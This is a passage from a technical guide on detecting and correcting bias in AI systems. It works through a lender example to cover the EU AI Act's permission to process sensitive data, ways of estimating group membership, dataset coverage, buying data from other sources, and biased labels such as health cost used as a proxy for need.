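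Condition (e) requires the lender to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The lender can keep totals, such as 800 approvals among 2,000 applicants, because they don't identify anyone. But it could no longer run last year's applications through this year's process and compare the results by ethnicity, so it would have to collect the data again for each new test. Condition (f) requires the lender to explain in writing why processing the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

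The second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with the kinds of harmful bias that Article 10 covers. But the paragraph "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

The lender could fall under both paragraphs. The AI Act leaves systems for detecting financial fraud out of its high-risk category for credit scoring, so the lender must examine its credit model for bias and is allowed but not required to examine its fraud filter. Yet the 20-point gap in the earlier example arose only when the two were used together. A lender that bought its credit model from a supplier would be only a deployer, with no duty under Article 4a to test either system.

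### What the critics asked for and what they got

The European Commission's original proposal, of November 2025, was looser. It required the use of sensitive data to be "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for others. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, supported the wider permission in principle because undetected bias might harm more people than the testing would, but they asked for strict necessity throughout. Members of the European Parliament adopted a position with that safeguard by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*), and both paragraphs of the final text require strict necessity.

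The authorities' other requests had mixed success. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where the possible harm was serious enough. The final text limits the kinds of harm but sets no threshold of seriousness. They asked for examples, and the preamble gives one: tools that score applications for public permits or licences. They also warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether organisations had a duty to test. The legislators kept the word and added the sentence denying any obligation.

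Equality bodies and human rights institutions took a similar position. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent the Senate a joint statement by their European networks, Equinet and ENNHRI, along with its own *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks generally endorsed the extension but distinguished between collecting sensitive data while developing a system and collecting it to audit the system afterwards. They considered that both might be legitimate but that each needs its own justification. The final article does not make this distinction.

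Disability and digital-rights groups were much more hostile. The European Disability Forum's (EDF) *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* objects that organisations would decide for themselves when they need sensitive data and how much, without asking the people concerned. It gives the example of sign-language systems, whose training data may include a person's face, expressions and way of signing. People with disabilities could end up supplying such data without pay or control while others own the product. EDF also reports that more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted children's data excluded. The final text neither excludes it nor requires consent.

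EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, argues that pseudonymisation is weak protection because advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people. It also argues that there is a gap in oversight because most of the AI Act does not apply to systems that are not high-risk. The risk of re-identification is a good reason not to rely on pseudonymisation alone, and condition (b) does not rely on it alone. The claim about oversight is only partly right, because data protection authorities can supervise any use of Article 4a, as the EDPB and EDPS point out. But the article does not require outside approval before processing begins, so an authority may learn of misuse only after it has happened.

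*AI Omnibus*, from the civil society law centre ECNL, argues that the extension goes against data minimisation and that sensitive data is only one of many measures against discrimination. That is true, but without such data the lender could improve its complaints procedure and retrain its officers and still not know whether the 20-point gap had closed.

The rules may change again. In late October, *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) listed the separate proposal to amend the GDPR as still in the legislative process. EDRi fears it would add further exceptions for sensitive data in AI development. The Commission and the EDPB have been drafting joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In June, *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggested that a final version could come by the end of the year.

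### Practice in the UK and the US

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 gives a more general permission. Organisations may use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, whether or not they use AI. They may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person. They must also stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing, whereas Article 4a itself contains no such right to object.

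In the US, the rules on collecting data about group membership depend on the type of loan. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex. But mortgage lenders must ask about ethnicity, race and sex so that authorities can monitor discrimination, and a lender may also ask in order to test itself for discrimination. For car loans and other credit without such data, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses.

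New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) points out that auditors often cannot get the data they need. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, an employer's selection procedure may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. At the lender, the ratio is 40/60, or 67%. Federal interest in such comparisons has declined since April 2025, when the president ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.

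### Five ways to obtain or estimate group data

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask applicants | Good if most people answer | People can refuse, but the lender holds the answers | A new question and a secure store; slow for past applicants |
| Infer from names and addresses | Errors can shrink or enlarge the gap | Nobody has a chance to refuse | Low where public statistics exist |
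| Use a trusted third party | As good as the third party's data | The lender need not hold group data, but somebody else does | Contracts, record matching and supervision |
| Compute on encrypted data | As good as asking | Neither organisation sees individual answers | Specialist software and a second organisation |
| Calculate bounds from separate datasets | Reliable if the datasets match, but often vague | No new personal data | Low with a few variables, then rises steeply |

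The obvious way to learn new applicants' group membership is to ask them. The lender should ask before it makes a decision, because people may be less willing to answer after being refused. If 80% of approved applicants and 40% of refused applicants answered a later survey, the apparent approval rates would be 75% for group A and 57% for group B. The survey would slightly understate the gap between the groups and greatly overstate both rates.

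For past applicants, the lender may have to infer. The US consumer bureau's method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the ethnic make-up of people with a given surname with the places where each group lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group B. For an applicant with that name in the west of the lender's city, the probability of belonging to group B is

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

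For an applicant with the same name in the east, it is 0.18. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname and district are unrelated. This assumption may fail if, for example, recent immigrants have different surnames from longer-established families and live in different places.

*Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposed using trusted third parties. Applicants could give their ethnicity to an independent body, and the lender would send that body its decisions with codes matching them to applicants. The body would report only each group's approval rate, such as 60% for one and 40% for the other. If applicants deal with the body directly, the lender never has ethnicity data to transfer, which may avoid the problem with condition (d). But the body would need its own legal grounds for holding the data, perhaps the applicants' explicit consent, and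 it would become an attractive target for thieves.

Encryption can remove the need to trust one organisation with all the data. In secret sharing, an applicant's device records 1 for group B and 0 for group A, then splits the number into two random-looking parts. For a member of group B, it might send 73,412 to the lender and 26,589 to a charity. These add up to 100,001, and both organisations keep only the last five digits of any sum, which leaves 1. Neither part alone reveals the applicant's group. The lender and the charity each add up their parts for all approved applicants, and their two totals combine to give 800, the number of approved applicants in group B. The two organisations must not pool individual parts, and they must refuse to calculate totals for very small sets of people, because a total for one person would reveal that person's group. It is also unclear whether the law would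 treat the charity as another party with access to sensitive data.

### How errors in a proxy distort the gap

The simplest proxy for ethnicity in the lender's file is the district. Suppose the lender counts everyone in the west as group B and everyone in the east as group A. This misclassifies 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The measured approval rates are those of the two districts, 58.9% and 46.7%, so the measured gap is 12.3 points when the true gap is 20.

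The distortion is large because group A is four times the size of group B. The proxy misplaces only a tenth of group A, but those 800 people make up a third of everyone it counts as B. Similarly, 5.3% of the people it counts as A belong to B. If the errors are unrelated to approval within each true group,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A among those counted as B − share of B among those counted as A),

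which here is 20 × (1 − 0.333 − 0.053) = 12.3. The ratio between the two approval rates also rises, from 67% to 79%, so a slightly worse proxy could lift the lender over the 80% line without any change in its lending.

If the lender knows the error rates, it can reverse the calculation by dividing 12.3 by 0.614. It could estimate those rates by asking a sample of applicants for their ethnicity and comparing the answers with the proxy, so even a lender that relies on inference needs some real group data.

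Errors related to approval are harder to deal with. People from group A who live in the west might be poorer than the rest of their group, and people from group B who live in the east might be richer than the rest of theirs. Suppose officers approved 40% of the 800 misplaced members of group A and 60% of the 400 misplaced members of group B, while the overall rates for each group stayed the same. The measured gap would then be about 25 points, larger than the true gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) found that sorting US mortgage applicants into racial groups with such a proxy could overstate the disparity.

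The lender can avoid assumptions about these errors if it accepts a range of answers. It knows how many people it approved in each district, and it might be able to find the number of applicants from each group in public statistics. In the west, 800 people from group A and 1,600 from group B applied, and the lender approved 1,120 of them. At least 320 of these approvals must have gone to group B, since group A had only 800 applicants, and all 1,120 could have. In the east, the lender could have approved anywhere from none to all of the 400 applicants from group B. Overall, it approved between 320 and 1,520 people from group B. The gap in approval rates is therefore between 50 percentage points in favour of group A and 25 in favour of group B.

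Ramineni and colleagues developed a more general version of this approach. In their example, a bank has data on savings and occupation, while a census has data on occupation and ethnicity. They go through the combinations of all three that are consistent with both sources and calculate the fairness measure for each. In 25,000 simulated scenarios, the resulting range always contained the true value. But for the difference in approval rates, the range averaged 57 percentage points, which will often be too wide to show even which group is worse off.

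They also tried using the average of each range as a single estimate. Its errors averaged almost zero across the scenarios, but their standard deviation was 15 points, so an individual estimate could easily be further off than the lender's proxy. The bounds were more useful on a standard income dataset, where every possible ratio between the two sexes was below the 80% threshold. An auditor could therefore flag the disparity without seeing anyone's sex alongside the model's inputs. However, the simulations used only three variables with two values each, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

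### What Airbnb and LinkedIn have measured

Airbnb began using Project Lighthouse in 2020 to look for racial differences in how guests fare on its platform. The project studies perceived race because hosts who discriminate react to a guest's name and photo, not to the race the guest would report. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman et al., 2022) describes the original design. An outside partner judges perceived race from first names and profile photos. Airbnb combines these judgements with booking records that it has made less precise, so that each record matches several others and the matching records include more than one perceived race. This makes it hard to work out the perceived race of any particular guest.

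Anonymising the records could also hide a real disparity, so Airbnb ran simulations to check that it could still measure the gap afterwards. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* adds three measures of the quality of the anonymised data. In December 2022 Airbnb reported that in the US in 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book, and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%.

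To measure a gap of 2.7 points with a margin of error of one point, Airbnb would need about 5,200 independent booking attempts from each group, even if the partner never misjudged anyone's group. It is also unclear how much of the gap hosts caused, since the two groups may have tried to book different kinds of homes. Academics, privacy groups and civil rights specialists reviewed the paper by Basu and colleagues, which gives some assurance about the method, but Airbnb produced the results itself.

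*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Osoba et al., 2024) describes a LinkedIn system that combines several of the methods in the table above. The system estimates members' race or ethnicity from their surnames and locations, then improves the estimates with a small survey in which members stated their own. Encrypted computation keeps the individual estimates hidden, and random noise in the results makes it harder to learn about any one member.

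In an earlier project, LinkedIn used such measurements to change how it ranked candidates in recruiters' searches. For each search, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi compared the share of women among the top results with their share among all matching candidates. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), they report that a new ranking method nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, with no significant effect on business measures. Because the project relied on inferred gender, it could not show how the ranking treated people whose gender LinkedIn had inferred incorrectly.

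### When categories misdescribe or endanger people

Accurate group data can still be misleading. Suppose group B consists of two communities of 1,000 applicants each, and officers approved 55% of one and 25% of the other. The average is still 40%, but one community is approved almost as often as group A and the other far less often. Finer categories would reveal this, but their samples would be smaller and their margins of error wider. People of mixed heritage may fit none of the categories, and a yes-or-no question about disability puts a deaf applicant and one with chronic pain in the same group.

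The lender can reduce these problems by letting people choose more than one category or describe themselves, and by checking whether its conclusions hold under different groupings. It also has to decide whether to measure perceived or self-described ethnicity. Perceived ethnicity is better if the lender suspects that officers react to names, while self-description is better for studying disadvantages that build up over a person's life, such as lower pay. But some crude category is unavoidable, because comparing approval rates requires putting people into groups.

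The danger of exposure is more serious. In the German-occupied Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the occupiers find Jewish residents. The officials who compiled the registers had not intended this, and a lender cannot know who will control its records in twenty years. EDF notes that even in ordinary business, organisations often find new uses for data they already hold, and that a rule against re-use achieves little if nobody checks compliance.

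The lender can partly address this concern by asking only a sample of people, using secret sharing so that no organisation holds a readable list, and deleting the data after each test. The EDPB and EDPS also make a fair point that failing to detect bias exposes people to harm, including many who never gave data for the test. In the lender's case, these are future applicants from group B.

That argument works only if the lender acts on what it finds. Equinet and ENNHRI say that organisations should process only the sensitive data they can show they need, and should tie it to concrete duties to prevent discrimination. Article 4a's second paragraph is weak here because it lets an organisation collect sensitive data to correct bias but does not oblige it to finish correcting that bias. The lender could set itself a stricter rule by collecting no ethnicity data until the board risk committee has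 set the largest gap it will accept and the chief risk officer has agreed to block any model that exceeds it.

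## Checking who is in the data and collecting what is missing

Group data also lets the lender check whether its application file suits the people it will use the model on. To do this, the lender defines that population, compares the file with it, counts the records for each group and each intersection of groups (such as older women in group B), and then decides whether to collect more data, narrow the model's use or stop. The figures below assume that the lender knows the relevant characteristics of all 10,000 applicants. If it has asked only a sample of them, it has fewer records to count and every margin of error is wider.

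### Defining the population

A credit model will assess everyone who applies, including people the lender will refuse, so a file of existing borrowers would not represent that population. Past applicants may also differ from future ones. Suppose a lender that has taken applications only in branches plans to take them online, and expects group B's share of applicants to rise from 20% to 35%. Its existing file describes only people who were willing to visit a branch.

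Training usually relies on the assumption that the records are random draws from the population the model will be used on. Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish (2023) point out that data on people often violates this assumption, because local populations differ from the population as a whole.

The lender could compare its file with a trial of the online form or with census figures for the area, but a short trial attracts the keenest users, and a census counts many people who do not want a loan. The comparison should cover the make-up of each group as well as its size. If most of group B's records came from one branch, the file could contain the right share of group B and still represent its members poorly.

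### Matching proportions and having enough records

A dataset matches the population's proportions if each group's share of the records equals its share of the people. Coverage depends instead on the number of records from each group. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) argue in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* that training data needs both matching proportions and adequate coverage.

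A file can match the proportions of the applicant population without containing enough people from each group, and vice versa. If a small community makes up 0.5% of applicants, a perfectly proportioned file of 10,000 contains 50 of its members, and a 20% test set contains about ten. A file with 5,000 applicants from each of groups A and B has plenty of both, but its overall approval rate is 50%, while the lender's real rate is 56%.

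Wrong proportions are easier to fix than missing people. The lender can multiply each group's approval rate by its real share of applicants and add up the results, which for the online service gives 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 40% = 53%. This requires the records in each group to be typical of it, and it cannot make up for people who are missing from the file.

### What 160 applicants can show

The lender's 20% test set, with its 960 officer-approved applicants from group A and 160 from group B, is small for measuring equal opportunity. The figure to compare is the true positive rate, the share of these applicants whom the model also approves. For a rate of about 80%, the 95% margin of error with n applicants is

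1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n),

which is 2.5 points for group A and 6.2 for group B. The margin on the gap between them is √(2.5² + 6.2²), or 6.7 points. If the lender measures a 5-point gap in favour of group A, the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 points in favour of A to 2 in favour of B.

The table shows three ways to reduce the margin.

| Test records | Officer-approved, A / B | Margin on the gap |
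|---|---|---|
| Current test set | 960 / 160 | 6.7 points |
| Add 430 applicants from group B | 960 / 332 | 5.0 points |
| Add 1,600 applicants at random | 1,728 / 288 | 5.0 points |
| Use all 10,000 records through cross-validation | 4,800 / 800 | 3.0 points |

Adding only people from group B achieves the same margin with about a quarter as many new records. Cross-validation needs no new records. The lender divides the file into five parts, trains five models, and tests each on the part left out of its training. The result is an average for five similar models, so the lender still has to check the model it releases.

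With a 5-point margin of error, the test would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time without changing group A's test records, the lender would need about 1,050 officer-approved applicants from group B in the test set. That would require about 2,600 applicants, more than the whole file contains.

Estimates for intersections of groups are much less precise. Suppose 100 of group B's applicants are women over 60, and officers approved 40 of them. About eight of those 40 end up in the test set. The formula gives a margin of 28 points, which would put the top of the range above 100%, a sign that the formula does not work for so few people. An exact calculation shows that if the model approves six of the eight, its true positive rate for such women could be between 35% and 97%. Even if it approves all eight, the rate could be as low as 63%. The lender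 therefore can't show whether the model treats these women fairly.

### Searching for missing combinations

Even a few characteristics can produce too many intersections to check by hand. Two sexes, four age bands, four ethnic categories and seven marital statuses make 224 combinations, or 600 if a combination may leave some characteristics unspecified.

Asudeh and colleagues developed a search that reports only the broadest gaps. The user sets a minimum count, and they suggest about 30 as a rule of thumb. The search reports a combination of characteristics if its count is below the minimum but dropping any one characteristic brings the count up to at least the minimum. If the lender has only 12 widowed applicants from group B, but enough widowed applicants and enough applicants from group B overall, the search reports "widowed, group B". It does not separately report widowed women in group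 B, because there can be at most 12 of them.

Asudeh and colleagues searched for underrepresented groups in the COMPAS dataset, 6,889 records that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating a tool for predicting reoffending. They set a minimum of 10 records per group. Every group defined by one characteristic met the minimum, but they found 65 combinations of characteristics that did not, 19 of them pairs. For example, the dataset had only two widowed Hispanic people, both repeat offenders, so a model could learn to rate all widowed Hispanic people as high-risk.

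They then tested how adding records of Hispanic women affected accuracy. Of the 100 Hispanic women in the data, they set aside 20 for testing and trained models with 0 to 80 of the rest. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%. Accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50% when the training data had none of them and rose as records were added, with smaller gains after about 40. But with 20 people in the test, the margin of error is about 22 points, so the experiment gives only weak support for a threshold near 30 or 40. The number of records needed also depends on how much a group resembles everyone else. Models trained without anyone from the group being tested were 59% accurate for men in the "other races" category and 39% accurate for women in it.

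A second algorithm lists the kinds of people to look for. An expert first excludes profiles that are unrealistic for this dataset, such as people under 20 who are not single. One new record can fill several gaps, since a widowed woman over 60 counts towards every combination that describes her. Finding the shortest possible list is too slow in general, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the profile that fills the most remaining gaps.

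The lender should count approvals as well as applicants, because the search ignores labels and would accept a group with 30 records and no approvals. Even with 30 approved applicants, the true positive rate would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so a group large enough for training may be far too small for testing.

### Estimating whether more records would help

Collecting more records does not always reduce the gap in error rates between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides this gap into three parts. Variance is error that depends on which sample the model was trained on, and it is usually larger for small groups. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit both groups. Noise is error that remains because the recorded features do not determine the outcome. Extra records reduce variance, but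 reducing bias requires a different kind of model, and reducing noise requires new features.

A learning curve helps to tell these apart. The lender trains models on random subsets of increasing size, measures each group's error on records left out of training, and averages over many repetitions. It then fits the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training records from the group and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the curve for group B's false negative rate, the share of deserving applicants whom the model refuses, is 2/√n + 0.15. With the 1,600 applicants from group B in the training data, the rate is 20%. Another 4,800 would reduce it to 17.5%. If the rate in group A is 15%, this would halve the gap. But the curve could instead be 0.8/√n + 0.18, which also gives 20% today. The same 4,800 records would then reduce the rate only to 19%, and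 the lender would do better to look for new features.

Chen and colleagues used a dataset of 32,561 incomes to predict who earned over $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people shrank the gap in false negatives between men and women by 40%, but their learning curves suggested that a gap of about 4 points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, perhaps because the job categories explained men's pay better. Finer job categories might reduce that difference. For book reviews, the curves suggested that more data on writers of the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

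These are projections from existing datasets, and δ is hard to estimate when n is small. The analysis by Chen and colleagues also does not cover biased labels. If the lender adds more applications decided by the same officers, the model will copy those officers more accurately, and this will appear as an improvement on the learning curve.

Later tools use such estimates to direct spending. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies, only six of which concern acquiring data. It lists Slice Tuner, which divides a collection budget among groups, and DataSift, which selects new records with fairness as one of its goals.

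### Buying records from several sources

Suppose the lender wants the 430 extra applicants from group B and can buy records from two other lenders. The first charges €2 a record, and 10% of its applicants are in group B. The second charges €5 a record, and 40% are in group B. Each group B record therefore costs an average of €20 from the first and €12.50 from the second, so the second is cheaper for this purpose despite its higher price per record.

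The calculation is harder with quotas for several groups, because the next record from any source might help to fill any of them. *Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration*, by Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish, proposes combining sources to meet such quotas. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) explains the method. If the buyer knows each source's size and mix of groups, the algorithm chooses the source that minimizes the cost of the next record plus the expected cost of filling the remaining quotas. With two groups and equal prices, it buys from the best source for whichever group is behind. A separate version handles sources whose mix the buyer doesn't know.

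However, every record from group B counts equally toward a quota, wherever it came from. Suppose the other lender approved only 20% of its applicants from group B. If the first lender added 2,000 of those records to its own 2,000, the group's approval rate in the combined file would fall from 40% to 30%. A model trained on that file would probably refuse more of the first lender's applicants from group B.

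### How added data can make results worse

Hospital data provides the best evidence that adding data from a second source can lower accuracy for some groups. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four datasets. They compared models trained on one dataset with models trained on two, and tested them on images from both datasets. They divided the test images into four groups, by source dataset and by whether the patient had the disease. In 43% of comparisons, adding the second dataset lowered accuracy for the worst-served group, even though the test included images from that dataset.

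The likely cause is that a model can partly predict pneumonia by recognising which hospital an image came from. Images carry traces of their source, and pneumonia appears in 6.8% of images in one of the datasets but only 1.3% in another. This shortcut improves predictions for sick patients from the first hospital and healthy patients from the second, but worsens them for healthy patients from the first and sick patients from the second. That pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases where results got worse. Removing images until pneumonia was equally common in both datasets often but not always helped. These groups were not demographic, but a credit model could learn a similar shortcut if another lender coded occupations differently and refused more people.

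Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied predictions of death in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They found that a similarity score worked moderately well for choosing in advance which hospitals' data to add. To calculate it, they trained a second model to tell two hospitals' records apart. Scores near 0.5 from this model mean the hospitals are similar, and scores near 1 mean they are very different. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals improved overall predictions, while adding data from the three least similar made them worse.

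The score was much less reliable for individual groups. At that hospital, adding the three most similar sources cut accuracy for the worst-served group from 75% to 50%, while at another hospital the same step raised it from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the fall. A test set of 400 from that hospital would include only about eight patients in the ethnic category "Other", so two more wrong predictions could account for it.

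In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested three rules for choosing which source of data to add to a hospital's own. The rules picked the source with the highest share of patients from the target group, the one with the most records from that group, or the one whose patients in that group were most similar to the hospital's. None of these rules reliably predicted an improvement. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy for white and Black patients, but nearly all of them reduced it for patients in the "Other" category.

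A better guide was what they call mean discrepancy: the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts will have an outcome and the share that actually has it. If a model approves 30% of group B when 40% merit approval, at least 10% of its decisions about the group must be wrong. In general,

mean discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy.

Sources that reduced a group's discrepancy tended to improve its accuracy, and part of that relationship follows from the inequality. A large discrepancy is a clear warning of bad decisions, but a discrepancy of zero does not guarantee good ones, since a model could refuse 100 deserving people and approve 100 undeserving people instead.

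Tan and colleagues recalibrated their models' scores on 200 extra records, but this did not reliably make up for a bad choice of source. With the worst source for each hospital, accuracy for patients in the "Other" category fell by an average of 13 points with recalibration and 3.4 points without it.

### Testing a source before buying

The lender can use these findings to test a source on a small sample.

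1. Ask the seller for a few hundred records with group membership, and find out who decided the applications and under what policy.
2. Compare approval rates within each group. A rate of 20% for group B, against the lender's 40%, needs an explanation before anyone trains a model.
3. Train a model to tell the seller's records from the lender's own. If it succeeds easily, find out which fields give the source away.
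4. Train the credit model with and without the sample, and compare the results for each group on the lender's own test records. Check mean discrepancy as well as the chosen fairness measure.
5. If no group does noticeably worse, buy in batches and repeat the comparison after each one.

The fourth step can detect smaller changes than the earlier margins suggest, because it tests both models on the same applicants. Suppose group B has 160 officer-approved applicants, and the new model approves 14 of them whom the old one refused and refuses 4 whom the old one approved. The true positive rate rises by 6.3 points, with a margin of about 5. If the lender had tested the models on two separate sets of 160 people, the margin would have been about 8 points, too wide to rule out chance.

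### Recruiting people for a test dataset

Sometimes no existing source covers the people a test needs, and an organisation has to recruit them. Sony AI, a research arm of Sony, did this for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). The dataset is meant to evaluate the fairness and robustness of computer vision systems, so it addresses a shortage of test data (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*).

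*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of photos that adults submitted of themselves. Three outside vendors recruited the participants online. Participants had to pass a short English test to ensure they could understand the consent forms, and they could withdraw their images later without losing their pay. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and median pay for the people pictured was 12 times the minimum. To avoid pressure on participants, vendors could not reward them for recruiting others.

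The resulting dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of the images came from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania. Most of the labels, including pronouns and ancestry, came from the participants themselves. Yet even this dataset has few images for many combinations of traits. Age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together produce 1,234 combinations, with a median of nine images each, and several of those images may show the same person. For one comparison of combined groups, Xiang and colleagues therefore included only groups with at least ten people. They also used a stricter test of significance, because many comparisons will produce some apparent gaps by chance.

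Systems for tasks such as detecting faces tended to work best for younger people, those with lighter skin and those of Asian ancestry, and worst for older people, those with darker skin and those of African ancestry. The detailed labels helped explain some gaps. Face verification, which checks whether two photos show the same person, was less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", and the researchers traced this to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the system less sensitive to hair, without collecting more photos of women, so a group with worse results does not always need more data.

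FHIBE has serious limits. Its photos are less varied than those in datasets taken from the web, which probably helps explain why many systems scored better on it. Collecting the original 28,703 images cost nearly $308,500, not counting fixed costs, which makes the method hard to extend to training data.

Paying people well may also have encouraged fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because they might not have shown the person who submitted them. It then searched the web for photos of 400 of the remaining participants, found 14 of them, and removed those too. Vendors had offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, including older people, and the removed images were more likely to show older people. A lender that pays extra for applicants from a scarce group could create the same incentive, and false claims about group membership would distort the comparison it was paying for.

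### Narrowing the use or stopping

If the lender cannot get enough suitable records, it can limit the model to cases the file covers. For example, it could use the model for small loans to salaried applicants and leave self-employed people to the loan officers. The restriction has to depend on something the lender may properly use in a decision. The lender could not send only group B to the officers, because it would have to know each applicant's ethnicity and treat people differently based on it. Narrowing the use also changes the population, so the lender has to repeat the counts. Group B might make up 20% of all applicants but only 10% of salaried ones.

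The lender should stop if a group will face the model in significant numbers, its members could lose a lot from a wrong decision, and nobody can test how the model treats them. For a very small intersection, there may never be enough records to prove how the model treats its members. Instead of waiting for proof, the lender could review every refusal in the affected type of case and keep testing as records accumulate. Stopping also has a drawback for applicants, since it leaves all decisions with the loan officers, who may be no fairer than the model.

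## Checking what the labels and features measure

Whether the loan officers treated the two groups fairly depends on which applicants would have repaid a loan, and the application file does not record that. Suppose these are the true figures.

| | Applicants | Would repay | Officers approved | Would repay, but officers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 4,800 | 0 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 800 | 200 |

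In this simplified example, the officers approved every creditworthy applicant in group A, 80% of those in group B, and nobody who would default. A model that perfectly copies the officers' decisions satisfies equal opportunity when the lender tests it against those decisions. When the lender tests it against repayment, the true positive rate is 100% for group A and 80% for group B, and the model refuses 200 creditworthy people in group B. The lender would still miss this if its file were complete, accurate and representative.

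According to the true figures, 10 points of the 20-point gap in approval rates come from a difference in repayment and the other 10 from the officers' mistakes. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, satisfying equal opportunity but not demographic parity.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes the same problem in hiring, where a company tests its model for fairness only against the outcome it trained the model to predict. It recommends sensitivity analysis, which means working out how wrong the label would have to be to change the verdict. If officers wrongly refused x people in group B and nobody in group A, the copying model's true positive rate in group B is 800/(800 + x). Just 43 such people, fewer than 4% of the group's 1,200 refusals, would push the gap between the groups past a 5-point limit.

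Four different faults can make a label or feature misleading, and a check for one may miss the others.

| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | A hospital predicts the cost of care in order to find the sickest patients | A more direct measure of illness |
| Past decisions used as the truth | The lender trains on officers' approvals | Repayment, or a fresh review of the applications |
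| Selective labels | The lender sees repayment only from people it approved | Outcomes for some people it would normally refuse |
| Noisier features | Short credit histories are a poorer guide to repayment | Accuracy of the features in each group |

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case of a proxy target, a commercial model that scores US patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th. The model did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical cost in the following year, a proxy for health need.

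They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The score was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it was not well calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination.

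The researchers estimated the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This benchmark is demanding because the simulation used each patient's actual health in the year the model had to forecast.

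A separate experiment shows what a developer could achieve by changing the label. The researchers trained three models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
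| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. The model also became better at finding ill patients, though worse at finding expensive ones. Doctors' judgement had raised the Black share much less. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

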